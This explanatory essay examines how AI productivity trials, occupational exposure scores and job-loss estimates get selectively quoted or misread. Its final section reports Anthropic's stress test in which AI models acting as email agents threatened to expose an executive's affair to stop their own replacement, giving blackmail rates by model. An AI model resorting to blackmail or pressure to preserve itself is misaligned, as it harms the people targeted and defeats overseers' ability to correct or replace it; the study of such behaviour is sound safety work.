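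Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. Every developer therefore worked both with and without AI, and the trial compares tasks rather than people. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers earned $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

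Across 246 tasks, those done with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The simple ratio of average times showed a larger slowdown, 34%. Judging by the developers' own predictions, the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this. A sceptic could have accurately quoted the unadjusted 34% instead.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR consulted had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The gap of about 40 points between what the developers believed and the measured result may be the trial's most useful finding, because much of the evidence about AI at work comes from asking people whether it helps.

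Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and how unreliable the AI was. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Domenic Denicola, who took part while maintaining a project that imitates a web browser, wrote that the AI did not follow the project's style, got stuck in loops on simple errors and needed constant checking. Denicola found it more fun to turn repetitive work into a game with the AI, but wrote, "I don't think it was faster." Denicola had worked on one task at a time and expected larger gains from running several AI agents at once.

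The results of the two trials do not conflict. Becker and colleagues warn against overgeneralising and write that their data are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The toy server in the other trial was a small new project. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI generally speeds up work on new code and helps less, or does harm, on old code, but they add that no study they reviewed was designed to test this.

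METR had little reason to want this result, since evidence that AI slows down good programmers makes the dangers METR monitors look more distant.

### How sceptics dropped the scope conditions

METR's own short summary, quoted in Willison (2025), described experienced developers using early-2025 tools on their own projects and ended "AI makes them slower". The word "them" limits the finding to those developers, but many retellings left out that limit.

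Fortune reported the sample size of 16 engineers but introduced the trial as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient. A sample that small is weak evidence about other programmers, and weaker still about other occupations. In July 2026, a year after METR published the paper, the Chinese news site Sina ran the story under the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI coding makes developers' efficiency fall by 19%"). The headline did not specify which developers, though the description below it said "experienced open-source developers". The figure was also slightly off, because taking 19% longer on a task means producing about 16% less per hour.

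The trial's date also limits what its result covers. *AI Makes Developers 19% Slower* (Moon, 2026) presented the result as research that METR had published in February 2026, which made a finding about the tools of early 2025 look current. The difference matters because, by Denicola's account, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was only weeks old and still a preview during the trial, and OpenAI had not yet released its Codex agent.

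Some sceptics were careful. Dubach used a headline about productivity not having moved, but wrote in the text that the slowdown was valid for its setting and "not a current verdict on experienced developers generally". *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) reports that people who liked the result used it to mock the hype, while people who hated it dismissed the method.

### The February 2026 update

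In February 2026, METR published *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a report on a second experiment that had run into problems. The experiment began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks.

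METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the ten returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Both also end at +9%, well below the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

METR did not trust these estimates, mainly because of *selection effects*, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours alone but two hours with AI.

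Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five jobs on which AI helps, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it. The measured saving is then about 8%, a third of the real one, even if the coin toss is fair and the developer reports times honestly.

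METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use it, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they could not easily say how long each task had taken.

METR concluded that the true gains for these developers were probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. That is a reasonable reading, though some of the problems with the data could have made the estimates too high. Developers told METR that they now chose jobs that suited AI, and finishing such a job quickly does not always produce something equally valuable.

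### "Still 19% slower" and "an 18% boost"

People quoted this update as support for opposite claims. Moon (2026), in *METR's February 2026 Update*, wrote that developers were "still 19% slower" and that the headline finding had not changed. The new data contradict this. Moon correctly noted that people who like AI might avoid such experiments, which would make AI look worse. The post also says that METR compared developers with AI to matched developers without it, which neither experiment did.

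On the other side, Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts claiming that new METR research had found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts used the figure for ten returning developers and left out both the 4% figure for the other 47 and METR's opinion that the data were unreliable. Bowley slightly overstates the correction by saying that developers "won't work without" AI and that METR could not complete the experiment. The 57 developers agreed to work without AI on some tasks, and METR thought that the selection effects involved a minority.

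METR's own wording contributed to some of the confusion. In the 2025 paper, Becker and colleagues defined the effect as a change in time, so a negative number meant faster work, and they admitted in a footnote that calling this "speedup" was "a mild abuse of language". In the update, METR wrote of an estimated "speedup of -18%", which read literally is a slowdown. Michels and colleagues, academics reviewing the field, seem to have read it that way. Their table of results lists −19% for the first trial and −18% for the second, and their text says that the second left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". In fact it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less. Denicola's essay uses the opposite convention to METR's, with a minus sign for the slowdown. A busy journalist could easily get the direction wrong too.

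Even a careful reader who reads every plus and minus sign correctly has many numbers to choose from. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and added three more.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 34% more time | The 2025 trial, without allowing for harder tasks |
| 19% more time | The 2025 trial, allowing for harder tasks |
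| 4% less time | The 47 new developers in the second experiment |
| 6% speed-up | The whole second experiment, by TFD's estimate |
| 12% speed-up | Tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially |
| 18% less time | The ten returning developers |
| 25% speed-up | The developer with the largest estimated speed-up |

Anyone could quote any row accurately, but the last is the most misleading. Each developer did about 14 tasks, so the one with the best result out of 57 was probably lucky as well as quick.

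There is no good measure of how many people saw the 2025 result but missed the update. One blogger, in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, recalled that the slowdown had been "all over the place" but had only just come across the update, months after it came out.

### Later evidence of speed-ups

In May 2026 METR published *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. METR asked how AI had changed their speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without it, and the value of their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use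 it to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, and the display might matter little to the project.

An intermediary could truthfully report "three times faster" or "1.4 times more valuable" from the same survey. Both figures depend on people's own judgement, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points in the 2025 trial. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, either because they were more realistic or because they overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

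Records of actual work suggest real but smaller gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million events from the software systems of 718 firms, such as code changes and calendar entries, to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to firms' software output. With agents, code review became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar result from a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in software releases. These studies allow two more accurate headlines, one about a surge in coding and one about disappointing software output.

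METR has since run a pilot experiment that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is strong evidence that better models help people work faster on this task. The 1.8 compares two AI models, so it would be wrong to report it as the gain from using AI at all, which is probably larger.

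### Forty honest studies of a useless tool

The studies so far involved different people, tasks and tools. But even studies of exactly the same thing get different results by chance, so someone can also create a false impression by choosing among them.

Suppose researchers run forty honest studies of a coding tool that has no effect on output. Because of random error, their results follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About 16% of results in a bell curve are more than one standard deviation above the average, so about six of the forty studies would show a gain above 20%. Those six would show an average gain of about 30%, while the average of all forty would be close to zero.

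A vendor who publicises only the six studies with gains above 20% has not invented anything, and each study would stand up to checking. Combining the six in the standard way would even give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 46%, which looks like firm proof. A sceptic can do the same with the six or so studies that show losses above 20%. Larger studies make this much harder. With 16 times as many participants, the random error falls to 5 points, and a gain above 20% would almost never turn up among forty studies.

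Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of how such choices affect people's beliefs over time. They call the practice *selective sharing* and took the idea from the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet emphasising research favourable to the industry.

In one version of the model, 20 scientists study a new treatment that works 55% of the time, compared with 50% for an old one. The scientists know only that the new treatment is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who think it better try it on ten patients, share the results with colleagues and revise their beliefs. Policy makers, who do no research, start out doubtful and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policy makers only those that make the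 new treatment look worse.

Everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same factor. A policy maker who is 25% confident in the new treatment becomes 33% confident after a trial with six successes in ten, and 18% confident after a trial with four.

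A trial of ten patients has fewer than five successes about 26% of the time, even though the new treatment is better. If all 20 scientists are testing it, the propagandist has about five such trials to pass on in each round. For a policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists, their results multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by about 7.4 in an average round, but the trials the propagandist passes on multiply those odds by about 0.04. Together they cut the odds to about a third, and the odds keep falling in later rounds while the scientists become nearly certain that the treatment is better. To keep the odds from falling, the policy maker would have to listen to about 16 of the 20 scientists.

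The simulations produced this outcome over a wide range of settings. Weatherall and colleagues found that policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when each trial was larger. With 100 patients per trial instead of ten, about 13% of trials give misleading results, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand do. Adding scientists often made policy makers do worse if they listened to no more of them than before, because the propagandist had more trials to choose from.

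In the model, reporting can slow policy makers' learning even when no one intends to mislead them. When a "fair" journalist gave them one result for each side in every round, they still moved towards the truth, but in many settings much more slowly than if they had seen all the evidence, or even two randomly chosen results. A newspaper that reports the Copilot trial alongside METR's and no other evidence is doing something similar.

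The model assumes that there are only two possibilities, that the scientists are unbiased, and that the policy makers start out sceptical and take each result at face value, without considering the propagandist's motives for sharing it. A policy maker can also count the same trial twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without double counting and found a weaker but similar effect. They also excluded runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer, up to 10% of runs. They write that a model alone cannot establish what happened with tobacco, and rely on historical research for that.

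The model fits AI coding tools even less closely. Trials of these tools disagree partly because they involve different tools, programmers and code, so there may be no single true value for the average of all studies to approach. The model also has one propagandist, whereas vendors and sceptics both select results, and their audiences only partly overlap. People who hear mostly from different sides could end up disagreeing more than the evidence justifies, but the model does not cover that case.

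Listening to more scientists helps only if their evidence is public. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

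## From tasks AI can help with to jobs lost

The two coding trials timed programmers at work. Nobody can run such a trial for every occupation, so economists estimating AI's effect on the whole workforce usually take a list of the tasks in each job and ask which ones AI could help with. This measures a job's *exposure*, meaning how far people could use AI in its tasks. It doesn't count jobs lost, but news outlets have often presented it that way, and researchers occasionally have too.

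### One job, six tasks

Most exposure measures start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. The best-known measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The title puns on "general-purpose technologies", such as the steam engine.

They and a group of raters who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI gave each task one of three labels:

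- E0: a language model would not halve the time the task takes at the same quality, even with extra software.
- E1: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time by itself.
- E2: a chatbot could not do so alone, but software built on top of one could.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose a clerk at the fictional insurer introduced earlier has six tasks. O*NET classifies some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and the scoring gives core tasks double weight.

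| Task | Weight | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to written enquiries | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Answer telephone calls about policies | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Update customer records | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Decide whether to waive a charge | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Write up notes of calls | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Open and sort the post | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 5 |

The job scores 5 out of 10, or 50%, on the measure Eloundou and colleagues call β, which gives half credit for E2 tasks. The score would be 30% with no credit for those tasks (α) and 70% with full credit (ζ).

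Converting this score into a number of jobs takes several more assumptions. Suppose the clerk's 40 hours divide in proportion to the weights, and AI halves the time spent on every exposed task. The 28 hours spent on those tasks become 14, so the week's work takes 26 hours. If customers send as many enquiries as before, the insurer could manage with 65 clerks instead of 100, but if quicker service brings in 54% more work, it needs all 100. The score is 50% in both cases, and it would also be 50% if the software proved too expensive or too unreliable to keep.

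### What the 80% and the 19% mean

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed. The invented clerk would be among the 19%. Both figures use β, and the second would change greatly under a different measure. Based on the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% did if E2 tasks got full credit. Someone could accurately quote the 3% to make AI look trivial or the 49% to make it look overwhelming.

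Eloundou and colleagues write in their abstract that these workers could have tasks "affected" or "impacted". Those words are vaguer than "done in half the time" and easier to read as a threat. But they also state that they do not predict when companies will adopt the technology, and that exposure does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them.

The ratings are also rough. The raters knew language models well but mostly did not know which occupations the activities belonged to. GPT-4 also rated the tasks and chose the same label as the humans about two-thirds of the time. The authors admit that one set of results gave barbers fairly high exposure.

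### The equivalent of 300 million jobs

On 26 March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They judged that generative AI could automate 13 of the 39 broad work activities in O*NET, such as processing information and scheduling. They assumed that it could manage tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale, which includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building but not analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work.

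They weighted tasks by importance and complexity, and occupations by their number of workers, and estimated that AI could automate a quarter of current work in the US. A similar calculation for the euro area gave 24%. They then extended the estimates to the rest of the world, adjusting for each country's mix of industries, and estimated that AI could automate 18% of all work globally, or "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs".

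The word "equivalent" matters because the figure adds up parts of jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of 1.2 billion people, that would be the equivalent of 300 million jobs, even though AI could not do all of anyone's job.

Hatzius and colleagues estimated how many workers AI might displace, but only for the US. They assumed "for illustration" that AI would probably replace people in jobs with at least half of their work exposed, and help people in jobs with 10 to 49% exposed. On that assumption, AI would replace 7% of workers, help 63%, and have no effect on the remaining 30%. They expected most displaced workers to find other work. Treating the exposed quarter of US work as the share of jobs lost therefore gives a figure about three and a half times the bank's own illustration. The economists considered the exercise too uncertain to include in their main forecasts.

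The shift towards "jobs lost" nevertheless began in the report. Its summary says that generative AI "could substitute up to one-fourth of current work", and a chart labels the most exposed jobs "Likely Replacement".

#### Exposed, replaced, lost, eliminated

Three days later, *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), from SHRM, an American association of human-resources managers, said that Goldman's economists "predict" that 300 million jobs "could be eliminated", though its next sentence added that new jobs have historically made up for those lost to automation. Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* correctly reported that two-thirds of jobs are exposed to some degree, but then said that up to 300 million "could be lost".

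Other articles relied on another news outlet's report of Goldman's estimate. *AI could replace 300 million jobs*, from the human-resources news site People Matters, draws on the Financial Times. It keeps the bank's wording, "exposing the equivalent of 300mn full-time workers", and uses "replace" only in the headline. Business Standard's *AI may automate up to 300 million jobs around the world* cites CNN, which was citing Goldman, and its opening omits "equivalent". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) kept "exposed" but attributed the exposure to ChatGPT alone, although the bank had written about generative AI in general.

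In all these cases the retelling cites its source, so the chain is documented. The bank's figure and *GPTs are GPTs* appeared in the same month and people often mention them together, but Hatzius and colleagues do not cite the OpenAI paper. The two teams worked in parallel from the same database, and each relied on its own judgement of what AI could do, so their broadly similar results confirm each other less strongly than two independent measurements would.

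#### How the bank restated other people's research

Hatzius and colleagues compared their 25% with five earlier estimates and concluded that theirs was on the conservative side. Their chart presents every number as the share of full-time-equivalent US employment "exposed to automation by AI". The highest, 47%, comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne and measures something different. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) explain in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs had a more than 70% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne counted whole jobs above that threshold, while Hatzius and colleagues added up fractions of jobs.

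The lowest estimate, 23%, comes from the consultancy McKinsey. The chart shows it beside a bank's figure and an academic one in the same units, so a client has no reason to suspect that the figures measure different things. A number can gain authority this way without new evidence, as the 95% figure did when consultancies repeated it.

The report discloses that analysts' pay depends partly on the profits of the whole bank, including investment banking, though the analysts also certify that the views are their own. This financial interest would favour the report's other big number, a 7% rise in the world's annual output, which is a reason to invest in AI. The press gave more prominence to the jobs figure.

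### Microsoft's list of forty jobs

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, used records of what people use AI for rather than guesses about what it could do. It analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations that Americans had with the chatbot Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. A language model separately compared what the user was trying to do and what the chatbot did in each conversation with 332 work activities from O*NET, such as responding to customers' questions.

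An occupation's *AI applicability score* combines four things for each activity:

score = sum over activities of (common enough?) × (completion rate) × (scope) × (weight in the job)

The first term is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the task, as judged by another model. Scope is the share of conversations in which Copilot showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The published score averages the result for users' goals with the result for the chatbot's actions.

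If answering customers is half of the clerk's job, Copilot completes 80% of such requests, and its scope is 60%, that activity adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the clerk's score. Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare occupations, so 0.24 does not mean that AI can do 24% of the job or that 24% of clerks will become redundant. The absolute numbers depend on the cut-off for "common enough". They show this with a different measure, the share of workers who have at least half of their tasks represented in the Copilot data. That share is about 0% if a task needs 1% of chat activity to count, and about 100% if it needs 0.01%.

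The first version of the paper listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. A place in the top 40 means that an occupation scored higher than most others, not that its jobs are in danger. Microsoft's top 40 included customer-service and sales staff, but also passenger attendants, restaurant hosts and models, whom few people expect a chatbot to replace. These last three probably scored high because their work involves giving people information.

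#### From applicable to eliminated

In late July 2025, Windows Central presented the top 40 as jobs under threat in *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025). The article attributed the threat to Microsoft's "latest research finding" and said "RIP" to journalists, among others. On 29 July the site kept the headline but added a statement from Kiran Tomlinson, the study's first author, who said the study showed where AI might change how people work and did not indicate that AI could fully perform any occupation.

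Other outlets were more accurate in the text of their stories than in how they presented them. Futurism quoted the researchers' statement that their measurement was "only a snapshot in time", but the story's web address includes the words "jobs replaced". Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, explained the score fairly but opened with workers' fears that AI would soon automate their jobs. Fortune included both Tomlinson's statement and the researchers' warning about the bottom of the list, that they had studied only language models and that other kinds of AI could well affect jobs such as truck driving. Gizmodo misread the bottom of the list as Microsoft's prediction of which jobs were safe from AI.

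In August, Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* responded to the coverage. The researchers wrote that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated" and that the paper had warned readers against drawing any. They added that O*NET leaves out much of the judgement and expertise in a job, and that it is almost impossible to tell which Copilot conversations were for work. They thought the method was unlikely ever to give firm conclusions about displacement.

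Gizmodo observed that Microsoft would naturally want to play down the disruption its products might cause. That is fair, but it is also fair to suspect the opposite, since Microsoft sells Copilot and gains from a paper that finds it useful in most occupations. Whatever Microsoft's motives, the researchers had no data on how hiring, dismissals or pay had changed, so they could not have found that 40 jobs were under threat, as the headline claimed. For the same reason, their paper does not show that those jobs are safe.

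The current version of the paper says it would be "a mistake" to assume that occupations where AI performs many of the activities will lose jobs. It gives the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Two other changes make the paper harder to misread. The title now refers to the "applicability" of generative AI to occupations instead of its "occupational implications", and the main text shows ten top occupations instead of forty.

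#### What became of the forty

Broady and colleagues, two of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Microsoft's lists with official employment figures. They could match 38 of the 40 highest-scoring occupations. Employment in these rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024, to about 8.6 million, though it dipped slightly in the final year. In the lowest-scoring occupations, it fell by about 1%. This is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, since the pandemic disrupted both groups and the data end in 2024, but the high-scoring occupations do not appear to be starting to disappear.

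Changes in employment varied widely around the average. Among occupations on Microsoft's top list, employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and 33% for proofreaders, but rose by 9% for technical writers and 14% for services sales representatives. All four had similar applicability scores, between 0.38 and 0.46.

Broady and colleagues conclude that exposure does not automatically lead to job losses. Yet they write in their introduction that Microsoft's results show writing, sales and customer service to be "highly susceptible to automation", an inference that Tomlinson and colleagues call a mistake.

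### Icebergs and recessions

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages. The researchers, several of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled 151 million American workers and more than 13,000 AI tools. They value those skills at about $1.2 trillion, though 11.7% of the $9.4 trillion labour market they describe is nearer $1.1 trillion. They count a skill as automatable if tools exist that would let a language model perform relevant tasks, so the index is an upper limit on what AI could do.

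Chopra and colleagues state that the Iceberg Index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects". They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the ground could shake but not when. The caveat is clear, but icebergs and earthquakes both suggest impending disaster, whereas AI's ability to perform a skill may make workers who have that skill more valuable.

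Two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, published a narrower measure in March 2026. Their *observed exposure* starts from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They count a feasible task only if people use Anthropic's model Claude for it often enough at work, and they give full weight when Claude does the task and half when it assists a person. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but observed use covered 33%. Computer programmers were the most exposed of any occupation, at 75%.

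Massenkoff and McCrory introduce observed exposure as a measure of "AI displacement risk", but the measure itself does not show that exposed workers lose their jobs. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than in 2022. That drop was barely statistically significant, and these young people may have stayed in other jobs or gone back to school.

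The researchers also estimated how large a rise in unemployment their method could detect. They gave the example of a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers would double from 3% to 6%. They wrote that this "should be visible" in their analysis, but they did not find it. Fortune (2026) reported correctly that companies use only a fraction of what AI can do, but the web address of its story contains the phrases "AI job losses", "Anthropic research" and "great recession for white collar workers". Someone who saw only the link could mistake the hypothetical scenario for a finding.

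Anthropic made its own error in the paper, which it corrected on 8 March, according to TechInformed. The labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were swapped in the chart of young people's hiring, so anyone who relied on the chart would have concluded that hiring had slowed in jobs not exposed to AI.

### What has happened to employment

Official statistics now show losses in some jobs exposed to AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had named 18 occupations, with about 10 million workers, that AI was likely to affect. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in this group fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%.

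The 0.2% fall is about 20,000 jobs across all 18 occupations. The headline's "heavy job losses" is fair for the particular occupations the article applies it to. The Daily Herald reports that the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the same year. The other 17 occupations together must therefore have gained roughly 110,000 jobs, and Bloomberg names medical secretaries as a fast-growing one. A writer could choose either the 0.2% or the 4.8% from the same statistics and leave readers with very different impressions of how AI is affecting work.

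These figures do not show that AI caused the losses. Firms also move customer service jobs abroad or cut them when business is weak, and the figures include no comparison with similar jobs that AI does not affect. They end in May 2025, so they miss any effect of the much more capable AI agents released since then.

Studies that do make such comparisons disagree. Tomlinson and colleagues describe the early evidence as mixed, with some researchers finding little or no effect on earnings, hours or unemployment and others finding less hiring of young people in particular roles. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, whose work Massenkoff and McCrory summarise, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6 to 16%, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. That could happen without any rise in unemployment in those occupations, because the statistics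 don't count people who have never worked in an occupation among its unemployed.

### Exposure as an early warning

People who use exposure scores to warn about job losses can reasonably reply that by the time a wave of lay-offs shows up in official data, it is too late to retrain the people affected, so governments need earlier indicators. BLS itself has used exposure scores, including those by Eloundou and colleagues, to decide which occupations its staff should research for AI's effects. Massenkoff and McCrory similarly argue for setting up a measure now, before any large effect, so that economists cannot later pick whichever definition of "exposed" fits what happened.

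The scores are also more likely to understate than overstate what AI can do today, because the raters in *GPTs are GPTs* judged the models of early 2023 and the Copilot conversations date from 2024. Customer service representatives ranked seventh on Microsoft's measure and second on Anthropic's, and their numbers are now falling, as we would expect if these rankings were a useful warning.

A measure of job risk should also avoid false alarms. Massenkoff and McCrory note that an earlier measure of which American jobs companies could move abroad classed about a quarter as vulnerable, but most of those jobs had grown healthily ten years later. Computing and mathematical jobs have the highest theoretical exposure to AI, but TechInformed reports that BLS expects them to grow by 7% between 2025 and 2035, almost twice the rate for all occupations, partly because of demand for AI systems. A student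 who avoided the field because they read exposure as a forecast of job losses might be making a serious mistake.

Counting actual use seems to make AI exposure a slightly better warning of job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the growth BLS projected for an occupation was 0.6 points lower. The theoretical ratings alone showed no such relationship. Massenkoff and McCrory call the projections independent of their measure, which is not quite right because BLS had consulted the same theoretical ratings when it chose which occupations to study. This overlap is unlikely to explain the pattern, though, since the ratings alone do not produce it.

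BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, an August 2026 resource for job seekers, combines five sources, including the OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic papers, and sorts 831 occupations from "low" to "very high" exposure. BLS says that the categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate how many workers AI will replace, and that "low" does not mean safe. The categories are relative, so some occupations would rank "very high" even if AI could do very little.

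The growth forecasts deserve the same caution as the scores. BLS has written that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past, and the 7% growth forecast for computing jobs assumes that this won't happen.

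## The experiment in which AI models chose blackmail

Many people read exposure scores, which describe what AI could do at work, as forecasts, and they misread a safety test in a similar way. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*. An AI model is *misaligned* when it acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it, and an insider threat is an employee who abuses access to the employer's systems. In the best-known test, models working as email assistants threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled their replacement. The most widely repeated figure was 96%, the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's best model at the time, made such a threat.

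### What the researchers staged

*Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article in The Batch, the newsletter of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional firm's email and a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the firm was giving up that mission and would replace the model at once, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers did not tell the models to blackmail him, but they discouraged milder responses, such as appealing to other managers. They counted a response as blackmail if another model judged it to be a blackmail attempt and a software check confirmed the email address and the threatening words.

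Anthropic was open about how artificial the experiment was. Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, named after the study, quotes the researchers as saying they "deliberately created scenarios that presented models with no other way to achieve their goals". They wrote that current systems are "generally not eager to cause harm" and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also suspected a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off. The prompts put the affair and the replacement side by side, so a model may have been inclined to use both.

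The 96% rate comes from the condition in which the model faced both a conflict with its mission and immediate replacement. Four other models in the table below scored between 79% and 95% in that condition. Some models had much lower rates in scenarios that the researchers adapted for them, and blackmail almost disappeared when they removed the threats to the model. The low rates for individual models come from *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, a TechCrunch report of 20 June 2025.

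| Model | Condition | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Mission conflict and replacement | 96% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mission conflict and replacement | 95% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta | Mission conflict and replacement | 80% each |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mission conflict and replacement | 79% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | Adapted scenario | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Adapted scenario | 9% |
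| OpenAI's o4-mini | Adapted scenario | 1% |
| The 16 models | No threat to the model or its mission | Harmless, with one exception |

The 96% figure comes from 96 threats in 100 runs of one scenario. The 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 98%, so repeating the same test would probably give a similar figure, but a different scenario might give a very different one.

### Stress tests, ordinary use and incidents

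A *stress test* is a search for conditions in which a system fails. Loading a bridge beam until it breaks shows how much weight it can bear, but not how often lorries that heavy cross the bridge. A *rate in ordinary use* is the share of real tasks in which something goes wrong, and measuring it requires a sample of real tasks. An *incident* is a single event outside a test that affects real people or systems.

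A simple sum connects a stress test to ordinary use:

rate in ordinary use = sum over situations of (share of tasks in that situation) × (rate of the behaviour there)

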